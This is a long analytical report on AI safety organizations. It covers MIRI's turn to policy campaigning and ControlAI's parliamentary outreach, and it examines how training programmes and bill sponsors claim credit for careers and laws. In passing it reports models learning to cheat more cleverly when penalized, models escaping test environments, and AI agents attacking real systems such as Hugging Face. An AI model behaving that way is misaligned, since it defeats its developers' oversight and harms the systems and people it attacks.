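MIRI had made bigger reversals before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on making such a machine safe. Readers may admire MIRI's willingness to drop a bad plan, or doubt its judgment because it has believed in so many different plans.

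Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He did not claim that failed research was a reason to expect campaigning to succeed. His argument is valid if MIRI could compare the chances of success for policy and research, but it had little evidence about either. MIRI was pessimistic about research because its leaders thought most of the field was avoiding the hard part of the problem, but those leaders had misjudged their own project in 2018. It based its hope for policy on a single year in which politicians had mostly listened.

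### The case for staying with research

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research in the longer term. She wanted more experiments, and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She thought it was more important to give government advisers and company leaders stronger technical arguments than to give the public philosophical ones. She also expected that over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation. MIRI deserves credit for publishing her dissent, since few organizations publish their own staff's disagreement with a new strategy.

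One commenter thought researchers might still solve alignment within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and progress came quickly once Einstein gave it up. MIRI may likewise have failed only because it had the wrong concepts. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect researchers to find the right ones in time.

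Another commenter worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and the field then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was not real. Someone at MIRI replied that it used other arguments too, but that it had to be honest about how hard it believed alignment to be, because its position depended on that belief. Without that belief, the same person would have been much less keen on government intervention.

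Looking back on 2024, Open Philanthropy reached nearly the opposite conclusion from MIRI's. It found that it had spent too little on technical research and that safety rules had met unexpectedly strong opposition. The two views are compatible, partly because MIRI formed its own at the end of 2023, before governments lost interest. The organizations were also answering different questions. Open Philanthropy wanted to know where more money would do the most good, while MIRI wanted to know whether the whole field would finish its research in time. If better models to experiment on had raised the chance of research preventing a catastrophe from 2% to 6%, for example, a funder would be right to spend much more on research even though MIRI would be right that success was very unlikely.

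Open Philanthropy and MIRI also differed on policy. Open Philanthropy was disappointed about ordinary safety rules, but MIRI expected those to be too weak and wanted a total halt. A government that rejects modest rules seems even less likely to accept a halt. In its communications strategy of May 2024, however, MIRI argued that lawmakers water down most bills because they don't grasp the danger, and would pass strong enough laws if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their children's. Few lawmakers believe this yet, so there is little evidence about what they would do if they did.

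People can do technical research and still want AI development to slow down. Paul Christiano, who proposed Redwood's injury project, leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that AI development should probably slow down now. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. His case relies heavily on experimental results, such as the finding that models learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize them for cheating. This supports Thiergart's view that technical work can supply the best arguments for policy.

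### What MIRI set out to do and what it reports

MIRI's communications manager wrote the May 2024 strategy, whose objective was to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". She rejected advice to be more diplomatic, writing that plenty of other groups already offered a watered-down message and that only the "full unvarnished message" would motivate such drastic action. She also admitted that MIRI was new to this kind of work, was probably making some mistakes, and found it hard to measure which channels were effective.

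MIRI named several projects in the strategy, so readers can compare its plans with what followed.

| Plan in May 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A short book for general readers | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025 |
| A detailed online reference | MIRI released a large online supplement to the book |
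| A public face other than Yudkowsky | He and Soares promoted the book together; the media highlights in MIRI's June 2026 newsletter feature Soares and Bourgon |
| A worldwide halt to frontier AI development | No government has agreed to one |

MIRI completed the work that depended only on itself, but its early claims about the effects of its publicity were generous. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that Yudkowsky's TIME article and TED talk "appear to have had a big impact". Its evidence was that the article had been TIME's most viewed web page for a week and had prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

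MIRI was more careful about the book. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it wrote that media coverage was not the end goal and that it was "early to confidently assess" the book's impact. It reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive and that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. The members' reported praise is plausible, but MIRI didn't name them, and they may have been speaking out of politeness.

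The newsletter in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) again focused on public attention. Its highlights included an opinion article in The Hill, a clip that went viral on TikTok, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. The item closest to a measurement was a survey that compared an audience's views before and after Soares gave a talk at Harvard. MIRI reported that the talk "made waves", but gave no figures. It had said in December 2025 that it needed to hire someone to work out which arguments and types of communication were effective, so it evidently knew that it lacked this evidence.

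At first, the new strategy cost no more than the old one. MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, compared with $7.7 million (by its later count) in 2020, when its team was at its largest. In a forum comment, MIRI (2024) said the year had looked quiet from outside because the shift took so much staff effort. Spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, and MIRI's middle estimate for 2026 was $8 million, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. The research is now mostly on governance, such as drafting an international agreement and working out how to verify it. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research but does not say how much it spends on this. It also says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, without giving either sum.

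In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years to find out whether donors would pay for its new work. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave, 195 of them new donors. Afterward, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's foundation also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's technical grants, so he apparently thinks both technical work and MIRI's new work are worth supporting.

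In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone at MIRI told prospective donors that its past was a limited guide because it intended to try things it had never tried. They said the book was an exception, since it showed that MIRI could succeed at something unfamiliar. That is a fair claim, although securing an international treaty is much harder than producing a bestseller.

All of this assumes that MIRI's message is true. If it is wrong, persuading more people does more harm. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy put the risk of extinction below 20%, while several people at MIRI put it above 80%. The commenter complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and produced no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another critic recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a program that improved itself, and had dismissed the neural networks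 that today's AI uses. A third reader answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, since scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. Someone else replied that people who forecast the climate in 2100 almost always forecast it for 2040 and 2070 as well.

Soares now sees some of those intermediate signs. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026) that recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked real systems fit his account of how AI learns. He compared companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in their laboratory, which helps with the fumes but does not make the potion of immortality work. His reading of the incidents may be right, but a dated forecast would have been more persuasive than an interpretation afterwards.

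### ControlAI's count of lawmakers

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. According to Longterm Wiki, it originated at Conjecture in 2023. A firmer link between the two organizations is that Conjecture's co-founder, Connor Leahy, directs ControlAI's work in the United States. Leahy and Miotti had less to give up than MIRI did in turning to campaigning, because Conjecture's founders had already conceded in 2022 that most of their research had not made meaningful progress on alignment.

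ControlAI (2026) explains its approach by saying that most lawmakers had never heard that superintelligence might cause human extinction, and that almost nobody was telling them. It expects informed lawmakers to speak out, then governments to ban superintelligence at home, and finally a coalition of countries to enforce a ban through treaties, inspections and sanctions, as countries do with nuclear weapons.

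ControlAI's review covers December 2024 to January 2026, when it had fewer than 15 staff. It had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, and more than 110 British lawmakers had backed its campaign. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. About 30,000 people had used its website to send more than 160,000 messages to politicians. ControlAI concludes that "we have proven" this approach works. It has shown that the first step, winning lawmakers' support, works in one country, but the later steps are much harder. The summary it posted on LessWrong includes no failures.

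The British lawmakers could also sign their statement without wanting a ban or believing that AI might kill everyone. In its three short paragraphs, they noted that scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then asked the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation, which for Labour members meant asking their own party to do what it had already promised.

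ControlAI's figures also overlap with those of other groups. It writes that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where MIRI's Bourgon was one of the witnesses. MIRI listed Bourgon's invitation to testify to a Canadian committee among its own recent activities. Neither group is being dishonest, but a donor who added up the two reviews could count the same event twice.

ControlAI has had one fairly detailed assessment from outside its staff, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which compared its campaign with eight others in Britain. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers had obtained 125 signatures in 16 months, 93 of them from members of the Westminster parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, had gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. lgonza and a co-author concluded that ControlAI's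 campaign was among the fastest in recent British history and that giving it more money would be one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

The authors disclose that they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied much of their data. Their first conclusion is reasonable on these figures. The second does not follow, because they compared numbers of signatures and staff but never estimated how much a signature reduces the risk. One of their own examples shows the missing step from signatures to policy. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 members of parliament to sign a motion on climate change, and within 18 months of the campaign's launch the government had announced a climate bill, which became law in 2008.

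lgonza's data also reveal a weakness in ControlAI's approach. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters. ControlAI had about one. lgonza presents this as a sign of how well-funded the opposition is, which is fair, but it also means that ControlAI had mostly persuaded people who do not run the government.

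### Did the campaigns cause the calls to slow down?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in a blog post that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan. The chief executives made their own calls in September.

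The employees wanted something very similar to MIRI's off switch of January 2024, since both would give governments the means to stop or slow development later. But the similarity is weak evidence that MIRI influenced them. Their stated reason was that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and they were in a better position than MIRI to know. Some of them may have first encountered the idea of a halt in MIRI's writing or in the publicity for its book, which MIRI could find out by surveying them.

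The letter's wide support also casts doubt on MIRI's theory that only a blunt message will work. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributed that support to careful wording. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, wrote "pace" where others had written "pause" or "shutdown", and left out the full scale of the danger. MIRI could answer that its extreme demand made the employees' request look moderate. That may be true, but MIRI has published no evidence for it.

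MIRI has claimed very little credit. Its June newsletter reported Anthropic's statement without suggesting that MIRI had influenced it, and encouraged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. A later post, *Meeting the moment*, opened with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the calls by chief executives and employees, and the "series of rogue AI incidents". In the Exame interview, Soares cited three hopeful signs: American export controls on Anthropic's models, a remark by Xi Jinping about not losing control of AI, and Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. The article reports no claim that MIRI had caused any of them.

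ControlAI claims more credit, and it has good grounds in the case of a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK, which Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) confirms that ControlAI drafted the bill. Days later more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, a much stronger demand than the earlier statement. But the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

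Miotti gives much of the credit for the change in mood to other people. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC, he wrote that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". The parliamentarians' request came three days after the warning, and less than two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

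The timing shows roughly what ControlAI contributed. In March, Sobel proposed an amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, giving ministers the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. By May, ControlAI had 125 signatures. The July attack came too late to explain either of these, but it probably does explain why dozens of politicians were ready to back a full ban by September. ControlAI already had a bill written by then and knew whom to ask. Far fewer lawmakers would probably have agreed without the incidents, though they might have had no bill to support if ControlAI hadn't had one ready.

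ControlAI's part in the American calls is less clear. Miotti writes that ControlAI had shared a different draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, but he does not claim to have written the one from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). But Sanders had already held a public forum in April on the existential threat of AI, so the incidents don't fully explain the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) later reported that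 the House and Senate versions were still in committee.

Neither group can count the calls for pacing as a victory by its own standards. Miotti wrote that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and MIRI wants a halt, while the employees asked only for the means to slow down. So far, events have supported Thiergart's forecast more than MIRI's plan, since people at AI companies have moved further than governments have. That doesn't prove her right about technical arguments, because the employees may have been reacting to what they saw at work.

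Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, doubt that MIRI's treaty will ever happen. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people, and warn that neither country could yet verify that the other had stopped. Bourgon had similarly written in January 2024 that early policy work might prove useful after a major disaster. If the brothers are right, MIRI's small governance team, which studies how to monitor the chips used for AI, may matter more than its bestseller.

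## Who gets credit for laws, careers and ideas

MIRI and ControlAI could both mention the same Canadian hearings in their reviews because hearings, like most results in this field, have several causes. A researcher may take a free course, win a fellowship and live on a grant before a safety team hires her. A bill has an author, outside sponsors and expert advisers, and sometimes a company that decides not to fight it. Everyone who helped can truthfully call the job or the law a result of their work, but very few say what would have happened without them.

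### What MATS alumni report

MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving cites as evidence that early bets succeed, publishes more about its graduates than most similar programmes do. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post by MATS, says that the programme has trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In another advertisement for the same summer, MATS limited the 80% figure to people who graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is probably more accurate, since recent graduates have had less time to find work, but the first post did not mention the restriction.

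MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Across all cohorts, it lists 101 people (95%) at an AI safety organization and 86 (81%) at a frontier developer. Few people have two employers, so the categories must overlap, perhaps because a job on a developer's safety team counts as both. Separate figures for the two kinds of job would be useful to anyone who worries that graduates may help developers build faster.

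The written summary doesn't match the table. It gives the share at safety organizations as "50–80%+", and says alumni mentioned new skills less often than connections and a stronger résumé. The table has 32 mentions of skills, 30 of résumés and 24 of connections. The analysis does warn that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and that the answers show the upper limit of what MATS achieved. It gives no response rate, but MATS has trained about 450 people, so most alumni are missing from the results.

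An older survey asked more directly about counterfactual impact. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit by an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, puts the survey's response rate at 46%. Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted some of the results in the discussion under the audit. Among respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In answer to another question, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

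The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines people who were fairly sure with people who only thought it possible. Thomas-Walters was more struck that about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is a reasonable guess, though some of them may have been willing to work unpaid because they had no other way in.

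Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and does not expect every job they get to depend on the program. He also quoted two founders. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had said that his organization "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thought that his organization's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. Hoogland's answer is more useful to a funder because it gives the size of the effect. Both men have reason to be grateful to MATS, but they also know better than anyone what else they might have done.

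### AI Safety Camp pays for an outside assessment

AI Safety Camp, which brings people together for part-time research projects, has run since 2018 on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. It commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. While the camp was appealing for money to survive, its organizers announced a preliminary estimate of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000.

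According to Thomas-Walters, the camp published the whole assessment, including the least flattering estimate. Arb also warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the subject, so alumni who seem to have advanced suddenly "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research in the first place." The camp had paid for the report, so this warning is more credible than the headline estimate. One critic complained that the assessment mostly asked alumni what they had thought of the camp. Another thought counting researchers was the wrong approach, because a few people produce most of the valuable research.

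None of the other 16 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had commissioned and published anything similar. She found that two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims and one gave the full cost of each result. None had published a comparison of its participants with people it had turned away. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

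Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programmes seemed to share the fewest details. Kidd believed the camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, and that richer programmes had little incentive to pay for one. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times and never published the results. If so, the main funder may know how well MATS works, while smaller donors and applicants do not.

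### What an added person costs

An invented example shows how much the counterfactual can matter. A programme spends $4 million, and 80 of its graduates go on to work in AI safety, which comes to $50,000 per person. If 50 of them would have entered the field anyway, the programme added only 30 people, at about $133,000 each.

Even $133,000 may be too low. Thomas-Walters points out that a graduate who takes a job adds to the field only if the employer could not have hired someone equally good. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled 15 of the 30 jobs, the programme has added only 15 people, at about $267,000 each. On the other hand, if the 50 who would have entered anyway each started six months sooner, the programme also added 25 years of work, which all three figures leave out.

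The organizers of one AI safety course used alumni's original applications to estimate how many had entered the field because of it. They traced 342 alumni from 2022 and found 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Only 20 of the 105 newcomers had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organizers believed that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. They claimed only that it had helped the other 85 find good roles sooner or do more in them.

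A plan written down before the course is better evidence than a grateful recollection afterwards, but the method still has errors in both directions. Without the course, some of the 85 might have given up on their plans, and some of the 20 might have discovered AI safety elsewhere, especially after ChatGPT made the subject famous.

### Two Californian bills

In California, an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping a legislator draft and promote it. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, according to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth-led non-profit, and Economic Security California Action is an advocacy group with a broader interest in economic policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

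The Center for AI Safety's 2024 year in review, *AISN #45*, openly reports the veto but lists the bill's supporters instead of explaining why it was vetoed. They included more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier companies, and 77% of Californian voters. These figures show that the campaign was popular. A useful review would also have examined whether the bill itself provoked some of the opposition, as Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy suspected of its first version.

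A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies and the public a way to report critical incidents. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, joined by the Secure AI Project but not by the Center for AI Safety.

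Still, the Center has some claim to credit for SB 53. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Newsom used his veto message for SB 1047 to announce a working group of experts, which helped lay the groundwork for SB 53. Without SB 1047, he would have had no veto message in which to announce it. A critic could answer that a less ambitious bill might have passed in 2024. Neither argument can be proved, and the Center published its review too early to make either argument.

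The table compares accounts of who deserves credit for SB 53. It draws on Newsom's statement, KQED's article, Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Encode's website, and a newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology policy organization.

| Account | Who or what gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Governor of California | The report Newsom had requested from experts; Wiener as author; no sponsors |
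| Senator Scott Wiener | The experts' recommendations; the three sponsors, in the last line |
| Economic Security California Action | A "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener, itself and the other two sponsors |
| Encode | Itself, as having "formally sponsored and helped pass" the law |
| Anthropic, in KQED | Its work with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table" |
| KQED | The working group, for the groundwork; Encode, as a main force behind a coalition of supporters |
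| Project Liberty | Encode; the Transparency Coalition; politicians eager for a victory; companies that feared a different law in every state |

None of these accounts is false, and their differences are easy to explain. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so he had reason to present the new one as the product of his own experts. The sponsors need donors, so they emphasize the campaign. Encode's claim that it "helped pass" the bill is careful, because it would be true whether Encode's work was decisive or marginal. KQED's evidence is valuable to Encode because a journalist had less reason to flatter it. But the coalition's work was a letter to Newsom from more than 20 organizations, and nobody has shown that he would have vetoed the bill without it.

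The business groups that fought SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, may also have helped narrow the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The analysis does not attribute these changes to anyone, but KQED's headline suggests that the industry had some influence. The sponsors don't mention the amendments in their accounts of the victory.

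A sponsor could make a stronger claim by identifying a provision that exists because of its work. Project Liberty comes close when it credits the Transparency Coalition with pressing for stronger disclosure in the final text. The Center for AI Safety is also fairly specific when it says it helped secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute by organizing a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. Readers can compare the letter with the budget, but to judge its effect they would also need to know who else was asking for the money.

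Organizations often use stronger verbs in their reports than their evidence supports. Encode's website uses the word "Defeated" to introduce its account of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in the text beneath, Encode says that it built and runs the coalition that fought the ban. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says that the group "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords. Outsiders can check whether a group "sponsored" or "organized" something, but "defeated" and "sparked" are claims about causes, which need more evidence than the fact that one event followed another.

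### Citations, quotations and adoption

Ideas are harder to trace than bills because people rarely record where they first heard them. METR and Anthropic both claim credit for the safety frameworks that frontier developers now publish. Both claims may be true, since one organization can propose an idea and another can be the first to adopt it.

METR describes its work with companies modestly. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and discloses that they have given it access to their models. METR's *Published company policies* includes two example frameworks, says they are not recommendations, and invites developers to ask for help. If a developer's framework later resembles one of these examples, METR may have influenced the developer. But METR may also have based its example on frameworks that companies had already published,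 so a reader would need to compare the dates.

The idea has spread widely. Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law, and the law requires large developers to publish a framework. METR and Anthropic therefore have a reasonable claim to a place in the table above. But widespread adoption does not show that frameworks make AI safer. Anthropic still has a framework, for example, but it no longer includes the company's promise to pause.

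Citations are weaker evidence than adoption. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, perhaps only to disagree with it. The Center for AI Safety lends researchers computing power and says the resulting 109 papers have more than 4,000 citations. MATS claims more than 7,400 citations for over 150 papers by its fellows. If a MATS fellow used the Center's computers, both organizations could count the same paper and its citations.

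The Center has a stronger claim to credit for HarmBench, its software for testing whether attackers can make a model misbehave. The Center reports that the American and British safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institutes had skilled staff and could have used something else, so their choice is good evidence that the software is useful, but it does not show that anyone made the model safer as a result. The Center's own paper on "safetywashing" also found that most benchmarks, even those meant to measure safety, largely track a model's general capability, so developers may learn little about safety from a popular safety test.

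When a politician quotes a researcher, as Boris Johnson quoted an FHI philosopher, this shows that someone noticed the idea, but a speechwriter may have chosen the quotation after the policy was settled. Percentages can be equally hard to interpret. *Impact Report 2025*, from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, claims that Gradient "shaped" 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. "Shaped" could mean writing a whole guide or improving a few paragraphs, and several other advisers could claim to have shaped the same guides.

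The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tries to influence decisions by publishing analysis and by training people who then go to work for the decision-makers. Its *Annual Report 2025* calls 2025 its most productive year of research so far, and its *Annual Report 2024* expresses pride in alumni who have filled policy roles in governments, AI companies and civil society. The alumni may well be GovAI's main route to influence, because an official can apply its ideas every day without citing a paper. But influence without citations is harder to document, and GovAI's alumni figures need the same corrections as those of MATS.

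### Why the shares add up to more than one

Suppose three groups campaign for a bill that will fail if any one of them stays away. A close vote can resemble this. Each group's counterfactual impact is the entire law, because there would be no law without that group. All three can correctly claim this impact, so their claims add up to three laws even though the legislature passed only one.

The opposite can also happen if any two of the three groups would have been enough to pass the law. Removing one group would not have changed the outcome, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the law would have failed if none of them had taken part.

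Overlapping credit can mislead donors. Suppose each of the three necessary groups spent $1 million on a law worth $2 million by some agreed measure. Each group tells its donors that $1 million bought a $2 million law, but together they spent $3 million on it. Yet if two of the groups were certain to spend their money anyway, a donor to the third was right to give, because the law would not have passed without that gift. Counterfactual impact is a good guide to a single decision, but the groups' figures should not be added together.

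Economists can use the Shapley value to divide credit so that the shares add up to one. For each possible order in which the contributors could have joined the campaign, the credit goes to the one whose arrival makes success possible. Each contributor's share is their average credit across all the orders.

For example, suppose a bill needs a senator and at least one of two groups, A and B. The three can join in six orders. In the two orders where the senator joins first, the next group gets the credit, once A and once B. In the other four, the senator joins after at least one group and gets the credit. The senator's share is therefore four-sixths, and A and B get one-sixth each. Under simple counterfactual impact, the senator would get all the credit and the groups none.

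Dividing credit with the Shapley value requires knowing what would have happened with every combination of contributors, and nobody knows that about SB 53. The result also depends on who is counted as a contributor. Adding Newsom, the working group and Anthropic would change everyone's share, as would adding funders such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk that supports Encode and could count the law among its own results.

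The same double counting affects careers. The Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving and MATS can each count the same graduate, and so can the organizers of a course she took beforehand. If each reports a cost per researcher based only on its own spending, the field spent more per researcher than any of them reports. Organizations could reduce the problem by naming the other contributors and including their spending in the total.

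### Better ways to find out

A funder could ask the people who made the decision, which for jobs means employers. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that comes close to this, the careers group 80,000 Hours. It reported 15 cases in which an organization hired a candidate they "weren't otherwise exploring". She proposes asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. Their answers would also cover who would otherwise have taken the job, which graduates usually know nothing about.

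Employers and legislators have their own reasons to be polite, so questions to them should be specific. Wiener would probably offer a compliment if asked whether Encode was helpful. It would be more useful to ask his staff which clauses Encode drafted and which votes it changed, because someone could check those answers against the record.

Documents can provide some of that record. The final report of Newsom's working group, published on 17 June 2025, recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 contains both. An Encode press release the following month also linked the bill to the working group, although Encode had good reason to present the ideas as its own. This is strong evidence that the report shaped the bill. Tracing texts also exposes overly generous claims, as Sandberg's footnotes did for some concepts he credited to FHI. But documents reveal little about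 private conversations, and two similar texts may both derive from a third.

Training programmes have a better option, because they reject many people who are nearly as good as those they accept. Researchers can compare the later careers of applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups should be similar except that one was accepted, so a difference in their careers is probably due to the programme.

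Thijs Bol and two colleagues used this design in a 2018 study of early-career research grants in the Netherlands. Applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the following eight years as those who narrowly missed one. Also in 2018, Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee applied the design to a Chilean start-up programme. They found that money and office space alone had no detectable effect on the companies' performance, but that adding training and mentorship improved it. MATS could use a result like that to decide which parts of its programme to keep.

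Selection in AI safety seems uncertain enough that someone just below the cutoff may be as able as someone just above it, so comparing the two seems reasonable. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise in which a senior researcher reassessed the promise of 60 junior researchers. The changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

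Readers raised two good objections. Most cohorts are small (12 to 16 people at one programme, 30 at another), so a study of a single programme could easily miss a real effect. Thomas-Walters agrees and wants programmes to pool their data. Someone from ML4Good, which runs short courses, objected that the best three participants in a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that these three are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a course. Both points are plausible, so the comparison is more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for extra places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

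Kidd worried about the more demanding proposal to choose some fellows by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and pick their own fellows, and he thought that slightly worse choices could do harm when human-level AI may be only a few years away. But studying past applicants would not change whom MATS accepts. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the records already exist and that many outcomes are visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings. Programmes would still need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

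MATS seems well placed to do this. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, roughly 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers. Comparing people on either side of the numerical cutoff at 600 would work poorly, because most people above it did not get a place either. The mentors' ranked lists are more promising, since MATS could compare the last people to receive offers with the first on the waiting list. Kidd said MATS was already working on a new impact analysis. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.
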